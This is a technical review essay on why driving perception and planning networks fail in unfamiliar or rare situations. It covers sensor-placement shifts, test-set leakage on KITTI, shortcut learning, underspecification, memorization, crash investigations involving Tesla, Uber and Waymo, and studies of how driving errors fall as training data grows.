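Tampuu and colleagues found by accident that a lidar network can depend heavily on where the sensor is mounted. Before their tests in May, the lidar had moved from the centre of the roof to the front. The lidar networks then drove only 252 to 604 metres per intervention, even though the researchers adjusted the crop to compensate. Shifting the crop by one pixel changed the car's position on the road.

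In *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025) measured how lidar arrangement affects object detection, using recordings from one country with the same labelling rules. Their company, TIER IV, runs a robotaxi with its main lidar on the roof and a bus with lidars at the front, rear and corners. A detector trained on the taxi's data scored 53.1 mAP on the bus's data, compared with 62.0 for a detector trained on the bus's own data. Retraining the taxi detector on a tenth of the bus data raised its score to 61.8. Almost all of this gain came from larger vehicles and bicycles. The score for buses rose from 36.4 to 70.9, but the pedestrian score stayed at about 65, so the average over all classes was a poor guide to the danger to pedestrians.

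A bigger change of viewpoint does affect pedestrian detection. In *Towards Cross-Platform Generalization*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) transferred lidar detectors from cars to a four-legged robot, whose sensor sits at a different height and tilts as the robot walks. On the robot, one detector scored 29.4 for detecting cars and 14.9 for detecting pedestrians. Randomly tilting the scans during training raised these scores to 43.9 and 46.8, without any data from the robot. The researchers then raised the car score to 58.8 by also training the detector on its own confident predictions for unlabelled robot scans and changing part of its design. Another detector, PointRCNN, started at 46.3 for cars and gained nothing from the tilting, so sensitivity to viewpoint depends partly on the network.

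Camera detectors vary even more. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) introduces CamShift, a simulated dataset that isolates the effect of camera position. Two sets of six cameras record every scene simultaneously, so traffic, weather and lighting are identical. One set is placed as on an SUV and the other as on a subcompact car, where the cameras are 50 cm lower and closer together.

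Embacher and colleagues trained six detectors on one of two camera setups and tested them on the other. The detectors lost an average of 19.6 mAP points, which they call overfitting to one camera setup. Two versions of BEVFormer lost about 7 points, while StreamPETR lost 37. BEVFormer uses the known camera positions to match points on its bird's-eye-view map to parts of each image, so it can adjust when a camera moves. StreamPETR's learned starting positions and later corrections depend more on the cameras it trained with.

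The detectors that received larger images lost fewer points, contrary to the argument about input dimension, so input size does not explain these differences. Three detectors received images of 1,600 by 900 pixels and lost about 11 points on average, while the other three received images with half as many pixels and lost about 28. The detectors' designs also differ, so this does not prove that larger images help.

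Better training data can fix much of the problem for cameras, as it can for lidar. Embacher and colleagues used a network to redraw the SUV's training images as the subcompact's cameras would have recorded them. Training on these images reduced the average drop in score on the subcompact from 18.5 points to 7.8. StreamPETR's score rose from 17.3 to 44.8, compared with 52.7 when it trained on the subcompact's own images.

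### Test images from familiar streets

All these comparisons depend on keeping the training and test data separate, and KITTI's standard splits failed to do so for pseudo-lidar methods, a popular group of camera detectors. In these methods, a network estimates the distance of every pixel in an image, software converts the estimates into a cloud of 3D points, and a lidar-style detector looks for objects in it. KITTI uses many of the same drives for distance estimation and object detection, but researchers had divided the images for the two tasks independently.

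In *Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?*, Simonelli, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2020) found that 1,226 of the 3,769 images used to validate pseudo-lidar detectors were also in the usual training set for the network that supplies their distances. PatchNet, a leading pseudo-lidar method, scored 18.2 on moderately difficult cars in the validation images and 8.7 in KITTI's official test.

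Camera detectors depend so heavily on estimating distance that an unfair advantage in doing so can change the result. In a separate analysis, Simonelli and colleagues replaced parts of PatchNet's predictions with the correct values. Correct box sizes raised its score from 16.2 to 19.0, while correct distances raised it to 41.9. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that size was the main problem for lidar detectors in a new country.

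Simonelli and colleagues then retrained the distance network using only images taken at least 200 metres from any image in the detection set. The gap between PatchNet's validation and test scores shrank from 9.5 points to 3.1 for moderately difficult cars and from 17.6 to 9.9 for easy cars. The easy-car gap is still well above the 3 to 5 points typical of detectors that work directly from images. *Is Pseudo-Lidar needed for Monocular 3D Object detection?* (2021) also separates the two sets by location, but removes only images taken within 50 metres. Simonelli and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining gap exists because streets in the same city look alike. If so, even images taken 200 metres apart may be too similar for the test images to be new to the network.

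## How a model that tests well can still fail in rare situations

A dangerous detector can get an excellent score, even on a test set that shares no streets with the training set, because the score is an average over all frames. Suppose a hazard, such as a person lying in the road, appears in one camera frame in a million, and the detector misses it half the time. Those misses lower its accuracy by only 0.00005 percentage points. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes about 9.3 hours to record a million frames, so the detector misses the hazard about once every 18.5 hours of driving.

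An ordinary test would not reveal this. If the detector is correct on 99% of frames, its measured accuracy on a million random frames has a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points, which is 200 times the hazard's effect on accuracy. More than a third of such test sets would contain no example of the hazard.

Liu and Feng point out in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that one misclassified frame may matter little, while a run of them can be dangerous. Suppose each encounter with the hazard lasts two seconds, or 60 frames, so that the car has one encounter in about 556 hours. If the detector missed half of these frames, with errors independent from frame to frame, it would almost never miss the hazard for the full two seconds. But if it misses half of the hazards from beginning to end and detects the rest throughout, its accuracy per frame is the same, and the car drives towards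 a hazard without any warning about once in 1,100 hours. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. At an average of 20 miles an hour, a fleet covering that distance with such a detector would completely miss about 90 hazards a week.

Training also adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average error on one small batch of examples after another. If a hazard appears in one frame in a million, about 999 of every 1,000 batches of 1,000 random frames will contain no example of it. Liu and Feng calculate how much this slows learning. Let $p$ be the share of safety-critical cases in the data. If ordinary cases contribute nothing on average to the adjustment that matters, and are individually as noisy as the critical ones, then an adjustment estimated from all the data has at least $1/p$ times the variance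 of one estimated from the critical cases alone. For the one-in-a-million hazard, $1/p$ is a million. Liu and Feng add that existing methods for rebalancing rare and common classes usually handle ratios below 1,000 to one. The shortage gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

This variance affects single training steps, so it does not show that the finished networks would give different outputs. The first condition also fits detection less well than it fits Liu and Feng's work, which generates dangerous traffic for tests, because a detector can learn something about a person lying in the road from examples of ordinary pedestrians.

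Developers can avoid the averaging problem by measuring the miss rate for each hazard separately, but only for hazards they have thought of and collected examples of.

### Shortcuts that pass the test

Some faults would stay hidden even in an unlimited test set if all of it came from the same source as the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. A small network trained on them did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned where the objects were and ignored their shape.

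At least three rules fitted the training pictures: shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test with the same layout and sizes could have distinguished these rules. Geirhos and colleagues use "overfitting" for rules that work on the training data but fail on new data from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails when conditions change, so it produces distributional overfitting without sample overfitting.

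Some of the driving detectors that did badly on unfamiliar data had learned similar shortcuts. The camera detector StreamPETR relied on where objects usually appear in nuScenes images, much as the star-and-moon network relied on position. Wang and colleagues' lidar detector drew boxes sized for German cars. Test data from the same source as the training data could not have exposed either fault.

Background is another common shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues cite image classifiers that recognize cows on grass but not on a beach. Similarly, if nearly everyone who crosses the road in a training set uses a marked crossing, the painted stripes help a detector find pedestrians. Relying on the stripes also improves its score on a test set from the same city. But there are no stripes near someone crossing between junctions at night, and the detector may be least reliable when a human driver would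 also have trouble.

A network's design can rule out particular shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the star-and-moon rule, because it applies the same filters at every position. But a convolutional network can still learn shortcuts that don't depend on position, such as relying on grass or stripes.

### Equal scores, different networks

If every network trained on the same data learns the same shortcut, the resulting error is bias. But sometimes several rules fit the training data, and chance determines which one a network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

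The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. The researchers also took BiT, a larger classifier already trained on about 300 million images, and repeated the last stage of its training 30 times. The table gives each group's average accuracy, in percent, and the standard deviation across networks. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The other tests use images altered artificially, with each change at its strongest setting.

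| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 networks' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. The standard deviation on pixelated images was 2.4 points, so the best and worst of 50 networks would typically be about ten points apart. Scores on ordinary images barely predicted which networks would do better on pixelated ones, so a company that chose among them by the usual test would in effect be choosing at random.

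The differences are still small next to the losses that all the networks shared. The average ResNet-50 network lost 56 points to pixelation, and no choice of seed recovered more than a fraction of that. The pattern was similar on ObjectNet. Two BiT networks gave different answers on 25% of its images, compared with 9% of ordinary images from the same classes. But each was wrong on 48% of the ObjectNet images, and given how often they agreed, both must have been wrong on at least 35%. At least about three-quarters of each network's errors were therefore on images that the other also got wrong. This agrees with Yang and colleagues, who found that bias accounted for most of the error that damaged pictures added. However, D'Amour and colleagues varied only the seed, and networks trained on different samples might disagree more.

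Lidar-based driving networks that all perform well in familiar conditions may still perform differently in rare ones. Tampuu and colleagues tested three lidar networks with the same design. All three drove well in familiar weather, but in snow the best drove nearly twice as far per intervention as the worst. Chance could explain some of that difference, but the tests in good weather did not predict it.

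Underspecification can also affect how reliable a network's confidence is. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina and differ only in the random starting point of their final training. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on photographs from the four familiar types. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for the familiar types, but the reliability of their probabilities differed considerably for the fifth. A car that uses its network's confidence to decide when to slow down or warn the driver could have the same problem, and a test in ordinary conditions would not detect it.

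### Rare examples worth memorizing

The usual way to reduce overfitting is to keep the network from fitting its training examples so closely, but this can make it perform worse on rare cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class as a mixture of a few common subgroups and many rare ones. Rare subgroups of pedestrians include people on crutches, people in costumes and people carrying ladders. Feldman assumes that a network cannot reliably classify a subgroup until it has trained on at least one example of it.

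Now suppose a training set of $n$ examples contains a single picture of someone carrying a ladder. If such people make up about one case in $n$, they will probably turn up again, and fitting the picture is worthwhile. If they are far rarer, fitting it is useless. One example cannot distinguish the two possibilities, so a network that ignores every oddity will also ignore many that matter. Feldman proves that, compared with the best possible method, the extra error is at least

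$$\tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of one-off examples not fitted}),\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subgroup. The fraction $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once. In Feldman's example there are 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subgroups, and the $i$th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten equally common classes, a method that refuses to fit the one-off examples has an error about 7 points higher than the best achievable 15%.

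Feldman measures how much a network memorizes a training example by the difference between its chance of classifying the example correctly when trained with it and when trained without it. The average of this difference over the training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. So a network can show a lot of sample overfitting and still be close to the best anyone could get from the data.

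Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on ImageNet by training 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the images. For each image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. About 32% of the images had a memorization score of at least 0.3, meaning that training on the image raised the chance of classifying it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing these images from training lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The memorized images were therefore somewhat more useful than average, even though some were mislabelled.

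Feldman and Zhang found more direct evidence in 1,641 pairs of images, where a memorized training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 points. The pairs included 1,462 test images, about 3% of the test set, and 1,298 of those depended strongly on only one training image. In most pairs, the two images looked alike. Similarly, a single recording of a person carrying a ladder might help a car detect another person carrying one.

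Memorizing a rare case may even help a model handle new combinations of features, according to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025). That would matter in situations such as Koopman's example of a construction worker holding a stop sign, where every element is familiar. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that memorization can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

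Memorization can also keep a network relying on a shortcut. Suppose branches shake in 95% of the clips in which a driver brakes. A network can link braking to branches, memorize the other 5%, and reach zero training error. Training then no longer pushes it to learn about the car ahead. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) presents a training method to address this, which adjusts the loss on each example according to how a second network, not trained on that example, classifies it. A close fit to the training data can therefore help or harm, depending on what the network has learned about the common cases.

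### A trailer across a Florida highway

Crash and recall investigations can show which part of a system failed, but they seldom include the training data or test scores needed to establish overfitting.

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot drove into the side of a trailer that was crossing the highway, and its driver died. The car had a forward camera and a radar but no lidar. In its 2017 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, concluded that the car's automated systems were not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and did not do so. The agency blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the Tesla driver for relying too heavily on the automation, which let him stop paying attention for long periods. Miller writes that the NTSB found that the vision system had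 failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky, but that is closer to the explanation Tesla gave at the time.

The immediate failure was in how the software interpreted the scene, although poor contrast in the image may have contributed. The radar probably received an echo from the trailer, but a trailer crossing the road returns an echo much like an overhead sign's. Driver-assistance software of that period commonly discounted such echoes to avoid braking for signs and bridges.

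The record does not show that overfitting caused this crash. The system was not designed for crossing traffic, so it could have failed without having overfitted its training data. A roof-mounted lidar would very likely have measured the side of the trailer as a large, flat surface in the car's path, though a simpler lidar scanning at bumper height might have missed it by scanning underneath. Lidar would have helped only if the software braked in response to the echoes. In March 2019, almost three years later, another Tesla on Autopilot hit the side of a trailer in Florida in much the same way.

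### A pedestrian in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car had cameras, radar and a roof-mounted lidar. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the lidar 5.2 seconds before. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, so she was roughly 100 metres away at that point.

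Uber's software classified the woman at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software recognized that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but a feature meant to prevent false alarms delayed any response by a second. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticized Uber's safety management.

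In this crash, the sensors worked, but the perception model misclassified what they recorded, and the prediction and planning software made the error fatal. The classifications might have kept changing because the training data had too few examples of people pushing bicycles, which would make that part of the failure distributional overfitting. The NTSB did not establish this, and the other faults were deliberate design choices. The lidar detected the pedestrian in the dark more than five seconds before impact, which was enough time for the car to stop if the software had used it.

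### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare and dust

NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, since October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarizes nine crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in November 2023. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not recognize that common conditions such as glare or airborne dust had impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the collision. In each of the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

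NHTSA suspects a defect in the FSD function that should notice when the cameras have become unreliable and alert the driver, which is a narrower problem than failing to detect objects in bad visibility. Tesla began developing an update to this function on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labelling, which NHTSA believes may have led the company to report too few crashes.

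On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall request. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and the agency is examining six more incidents. The case was still open in July, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for records about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The request also asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and direct sunlight.

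Both the sensors and the software seem to have failed. Glare and dust degraded the images, and the software did not recognize the degradation in time. How much each contributed is uncertain, partly because Tesla claimed in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the camera system's loss of performance in glare. If so, in some of these crashes the camera chip may have recorded useful information that later processing discarded. NHTSA has asked whether the technique would have improved detection in each crash.

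Without Tesla's training data, nobody outside the company can tell whether FSD had learned from too few scenes with glare and dust. The late warnings fit a problem that D'Amour and colleagues found in their retina networks, whose confidence looked sound in ordinary tests but could become unreliable with an unfamiliar camera. Lidar would probably have helped in glare because it supplies its own light. How much it helped in dust or fog would have depended on how dense they were, since both scatter laser pulses. Radar, which Tesla began removing in 2021, works better in dust and fog.

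### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the incident that led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2025, a driverless Waymo equipped with cameras, lidar and radar detected a school bus and stopped for it. The car then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and passed the extended stop arm on the other side.

Waymo recalled its software that December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect in which cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could start moving again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The description also mentions features that keep Waymo's cars from impeding priority vehicles, which suggests that a rule written for another purpose may have played a part.

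Waymo finished updating its cars with the fix in November 2025, but the Austin school district reported further incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026. The NTSB opened an investigation, which had not yet determined a probable cause. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles, was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to the website Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Without the total number of incidents and the miles driven before and after the update, the agency's statement does not show whether the incident rate fell.

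The cars usually slowed or stopped, so they had evidently detected the bus. The most likely fault was in the decision to drive on, though the software may also have misread the lights or the stop arm. Nothing in the record shows overfitting. Stopped school buses are common in the United States, and Waymo knew about the fault when it updated the software. More accurate distance measurements would have made little difference, because a driver has to wait for the lights to stop flashing, and ordinary lidar cannot distinguish a red light from a green one.

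## Does more training data reduce the risk of rare failures?

Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses even after the company had found the fault and changed its software. More driving removes a rare failure only if a car meets the situation that causes it, someone recognizes what went wrong, and retraining teaches the network to respond correctly. Tesla's case for relying on its fleet depends on all three steps succeeding often enough. The rarer a situation is, the longer a fleet usually takes to meet it.

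### How fast new situations run out

Suppose every moment of driving belongs to one of many kinds of situation, and kind $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the total. A company records $n$ situations at random. The chance that none of them is of kind $i$ is $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected share of future driving that consists of kinds missing from the recordings is

$$U_n=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

If all the kinds are equally common, $U_n$ shrinks exponentially, as in both of Koopman's examples. But some kinds are probably far rarer than others. In a standard model of this, the frequency of the $i$th most common kind falls as $i^{-b}$, with $b$ greater than 1. A smaller $b$ means rare kinds make up more of the total.

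A kind has usually turned up by the time $n$ reaches $1/p_i$, so $n$ recordings cover roughly the $n^{1/b}$ most common kinds. All the kinds beyond the $k$th together make up a share of about $k^{-(b-1)}$. Putting $k=n^{1/b}$ into that expression gives

$$U_n\;\propto\;n^{-(1-1/b)}$$

At $b=2$, the unseen share falls in proportion to the inverse square root of the amount of training data, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as much data. At $b=1.25$, the same reduction takes 100,000 times as much.

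| Situations recorded | Unseen share, $b=2$ | Unseen share, $b=1.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 17% |
| 1 million | 0.07% | 6.8% |
| 1 billion | 0.002% | 1.7% |

A company can estimate $U_n$ without knowing $b$ by counting one-offs, the recordings that are the only ones of their kind. The expected number of one-offs is $n\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, and dividing it by $n$ gives almost exactly $U_n$. In Feldman's example about memorization, 17% of the training examples were one-offs, so about 17% of new examples would belong to a subgroup that the network had never trained on. Deciding what counts as a kind is hard. If a cyclist in rain and a cyclist in sun count as different kinds, the unseen share is much larger than if they count as the same kind.

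$U_n$ is also not a failure rate, because a network may handle an unfamiliar situation that resembles familiar ones and may fail in a situation it has often trained on. The formula also assumes that the company records the same mix of driving that its cars will later encounter, so a billion recordings from Phoenix would provide very little information about driving in snow.

### When ordinary driving drowns out the rare case

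Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), who lead Mobileye, argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that networks trained to imitate drivers learn even more slowly than this. In their view, one example of a rare situation is not enough, because training on ordinary driving keeps disturbing what the network has learned from it.

They show how with a small artificial task. In 90% of the examples, the input is of one common type with two right answers, much as a driver can often either slow down or keep going. The training data include only one of the two, picked at random. The other 10% come from many rare types, whose frequencies fall as $i^{-b}$, and each rare type has a single right answer. They train a network with one hidden layer on one example at a time.

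Consider the adjustment that the network has to make to get one rare type right. If that type has frequency $p$, it turns up about $pT$ times in $T$ training steps, and each time it pushes the weights in the same direction. The common examples push too, but at random, because their recorded answers vary. These pushes cancel on average. They do not cancel exactly, and like the steps of a random walk they add up to about $\sqrt T$. The input has $d$ dimensions, and only about $1/\sqrt d$ of a random push falls along the one direction that matters for the rare type. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

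$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}}=p\sqrt{Td}$$

The network learns the rare type reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, which requires

$$T\gtrsim\frac{1}{d\,p^2}$$

A situation that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to encounter but a hundred times as long to learn. Under the power law for frequencies, this halves the exponent from the previous calculation. The share of situations not yet learned shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$ at $b=2$ and as $T^{-1/10}$ at $b=1.25$, so cutting that share tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data at $b=2$ and 10 billion times as much at $b=1.25$.

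The mechanism is plausible for networks that copy steering and braking, because the noise comes from situations with several acceptable actions. It applies much less to perception. Whether a pedestrian is standing at a certain spot normally has one right answer, so a detector trained on labelled objects would receive little of this noise. The model therefore gives no reason to expect camera detectors to learn rare objects more slowly than lidar detectors.

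It even predicts that a larger input helps. A one-in-a-million situation needs about a billion training steps when $d=1{,}000$, but only about a million when $d$ is a million, which is roughly how many it takes to encounter the situation once. This is the opposite of Elluswamy's worry about two billion tokens. The benefit is probably much smaller in practice, because it depends on the noise spreading evenly over all the input's dimensions, and real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels.

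The slowdown in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example is a limit of the training method, not the fundamental, information-theoretic limit they call it. Each rare type has one fixed answer, so a program that stored its examples in a table would get a rare type right after a single example. The slowdown may also be temporary. In the network they construct to solve the task, the hidden units that handle rare types do not respond to common examples, and training does not adjust the incoming weights of a unit that isn't responding. Once training had produced this arrangement, the noise would stop reaching those units. They conjecture, without proof, that the problem is worse in deep networks than in their simple one.

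### The exponent from language models

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the "Chinchilla law" for language models as evidence that real systems learn this slowly. They write that error under this law shrinks as $T^{-\alpha}$, where $T$ is the amount of training data and $\alpha$ is below 0.1. At $\alpha=0.1$, making errors a hundred times rarer would take $10^{20}$ times as much data.

The original paper gives a different number. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted their results with

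$$L=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $L$ is the error in predicting the next token, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The exponent for data is 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the software used for this fit had stopped too early, and their own fit to data reconstructed from the paper gave 0.366.

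The figure below 0.1 matches an older study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which reported an exponent of 0.095 for data. The study used a formula without a constant term for the error that comes from unpredictable text. Leaving out that term makes learning look slower, because this error is then counted as error that more data should remove.

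Cutting the removable error a hundredfold takes about 14 million times as much data with an exponent of 0.28, and about 300,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.366. Both figures are still discouraging, but they are at least a trillion times smaller than Mobileye's.

The correction makes the theory fit better. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare natural language to the case $b=2$, for which their model predicts an exponent of 0.25, close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann's team measured. But other explanations also fit. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula with no adjustable numbers to predict the exponents of small language models from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Slow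 progress in language models is therefore weak evidence that ambiguous choices cause slow progress in driving networks.

### A fleet that finds one failure a day

Mobileye's earlier calculation covers how long it takes to find rare failures, not how well a system learns from them. In their 2024 essay on bias and variance, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz imagine 1,000 corner cases, each arising once in a billion hours of driving, which together cause one failure per million hours. A million cars driving an hour a day would meet one of these cases each day. They assume that the company fixes every case it meets, perfectly and without creating new ones. Mobileye's target in its work with carmakers is one failure per ten million hours, so 900 of the 1,000 cases must be fixed. They estimate that this would take around three years.

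That is too short on the essay's own assumptions, because each fix makes the next discovery slower. When 500 cases remain, the fleet meets one every two days, and when 200 remain, one every five days. With $k$ cases left, the average wait is $1000/k$ days, so the expected time to fix 900 is

$$\sum_{k=101}^{1000}\frac{1000}{k}\approx 2{,}298\text{ days}\approx 6.3\text{ years}$$

The first hundred fixes take about 105 days and the last hundred about 690. Making failures ten times rarer still would take another 6.2 years.

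A larger fleet shortens this time in proportion. The same 900 cases would take about 1.4 years at 4.4 million hours a day, the rate implied by Elluswamy's figure for Tesla. If only half of the attempted repairs worked, the time would double. The number of cases matters far more. If the same overall failure rate were spread over 100,000 corner cases instead of 1,000, the million-car fleet would need about 630 years.

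The calculation also treats every corner case as separate. If training on one case taught the network to handle nine similar ones, the fleet would need only about a tenth of the time. Such generalization is the main thing that could make Tesla's plan work, and experiments can measure it.

### What happened when researchers added data

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a network to predict a human driver's path over the next three seconds from camera images. They used training sets of 16 to 8,192 hours from more than ten countries, each set containing all the smaller ones, and tested on separate regions. The average error at the end of the path kept falling as they added data, but doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced it only from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. They estimated that reducing the error by a further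 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000.

The last figure depends more on the network than on driving. The fitted curve levels off only about 7% below the error at 8,192 hours, so a 5% improvement is most of what this network could gain from more data. When the researchers replaced its image-processing part with a larger one, increasing the total from 18.4 to 31.5 million weights, it reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours. Much of the error that seemed to come from a shortage of data was evidently bias, caused by too small a network.

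With up to 1,024 hours of training data, networks with three cameras had about the same overall error as networks with one. In the 512-hour comparison, the three-camera networks did 4% to 5% better in turns and lane changes, where the side views matter most. This is another small piece of evidence against the idea that a larger input causes overfitting.

The closed-loop results were worse. In a simulator, the networks drove farther before leaving the road as the training data grew to 256 hours, but the distance levelled off at about one kilometre. A larger planning component did not help. Naumann and colleagues partly blame imitation learning, because small steering errors carry the car into positions human drivers seldom reach, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The test used only two highway scenarios with little traffic, and its images differed from real ones. The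 test shows that a better score on recordings may not mean better driving, but it gives little idea of how much data a well-designed system needs.

*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a larger study by a team that included the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, also found that closed-loop gains slowed. It used 4 million recorded clips, about 30,000 hours of driving. The network received lidar points and images from seven cameras. Its error on recorded drives fell as $X^{-0.188}$, where $X$ is the number of clips, so halving the error took about 40 times as much data. In closed-loop tests on 100 reconstructed scenes, the scores for following the route and for efficiency rose steadily, while the safety score rose quickly at first but slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 clips. Returns diminished even with lidar, although the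 study had no camera-only version for comparison.

Waymo got a more encouraging result with much more data. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used about 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers to train 84 networks of different sizes. They increased network size and data together, and closed-loop failures kept falling as they used more computing power for training. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The failures fell towards a constant above zero. The team suspects this floor comes from the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and the simplified input, but it could also reflect real unpredictability in traffic.

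Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed the closed-loop gains because they compared networks of different designs. That does not explain the NVIDIA and Li Auto results, since both teams also varied the amount of data for a fixed design. A more likely reason is that Waymo's networks received lists of tracked objects, road lines and traffic lights, so the simulator did not have to produce realistic images. Because of this input, the study does not measure how well a detector learns to find a rare object.

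Average scores also don't show what networks learn from the extra data. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained driving networks on up to 80,000 nine-second scenes. They then tested whether a linear probe, a simple classifier, could predict another car's future position from a network's internal activity. If it can, the network represents that position in a fairly direct form.

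With more training data, the networks got better at ignoring cars that would stay far away, but they still did not distinguish nearby cars that were approaching from those moving away. Before a collision, the imitation network's signal for the area around the car became clearly stronger only in the last ten steps (one second), which is too late to avoid most crashes. The networks also drove worse when the researchers removed all other traffic, which should have made the task easier. This suggests that the networks relied on a shortcut, such as using other cars to work out where the road goes, and this reliance weakened as the training data grew.

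| | Training data | Network's input | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naumann and colleagues | up to 8,192 hours | one or three cameras | no gain after 256 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues | up to about 30,000 hours | seven cameras and lidar | safety gains slow after roughly 1,500 to 5,000 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | about 447,000 hours | tracked objects, map and traffic lights | failures keep falling, towards a constant |
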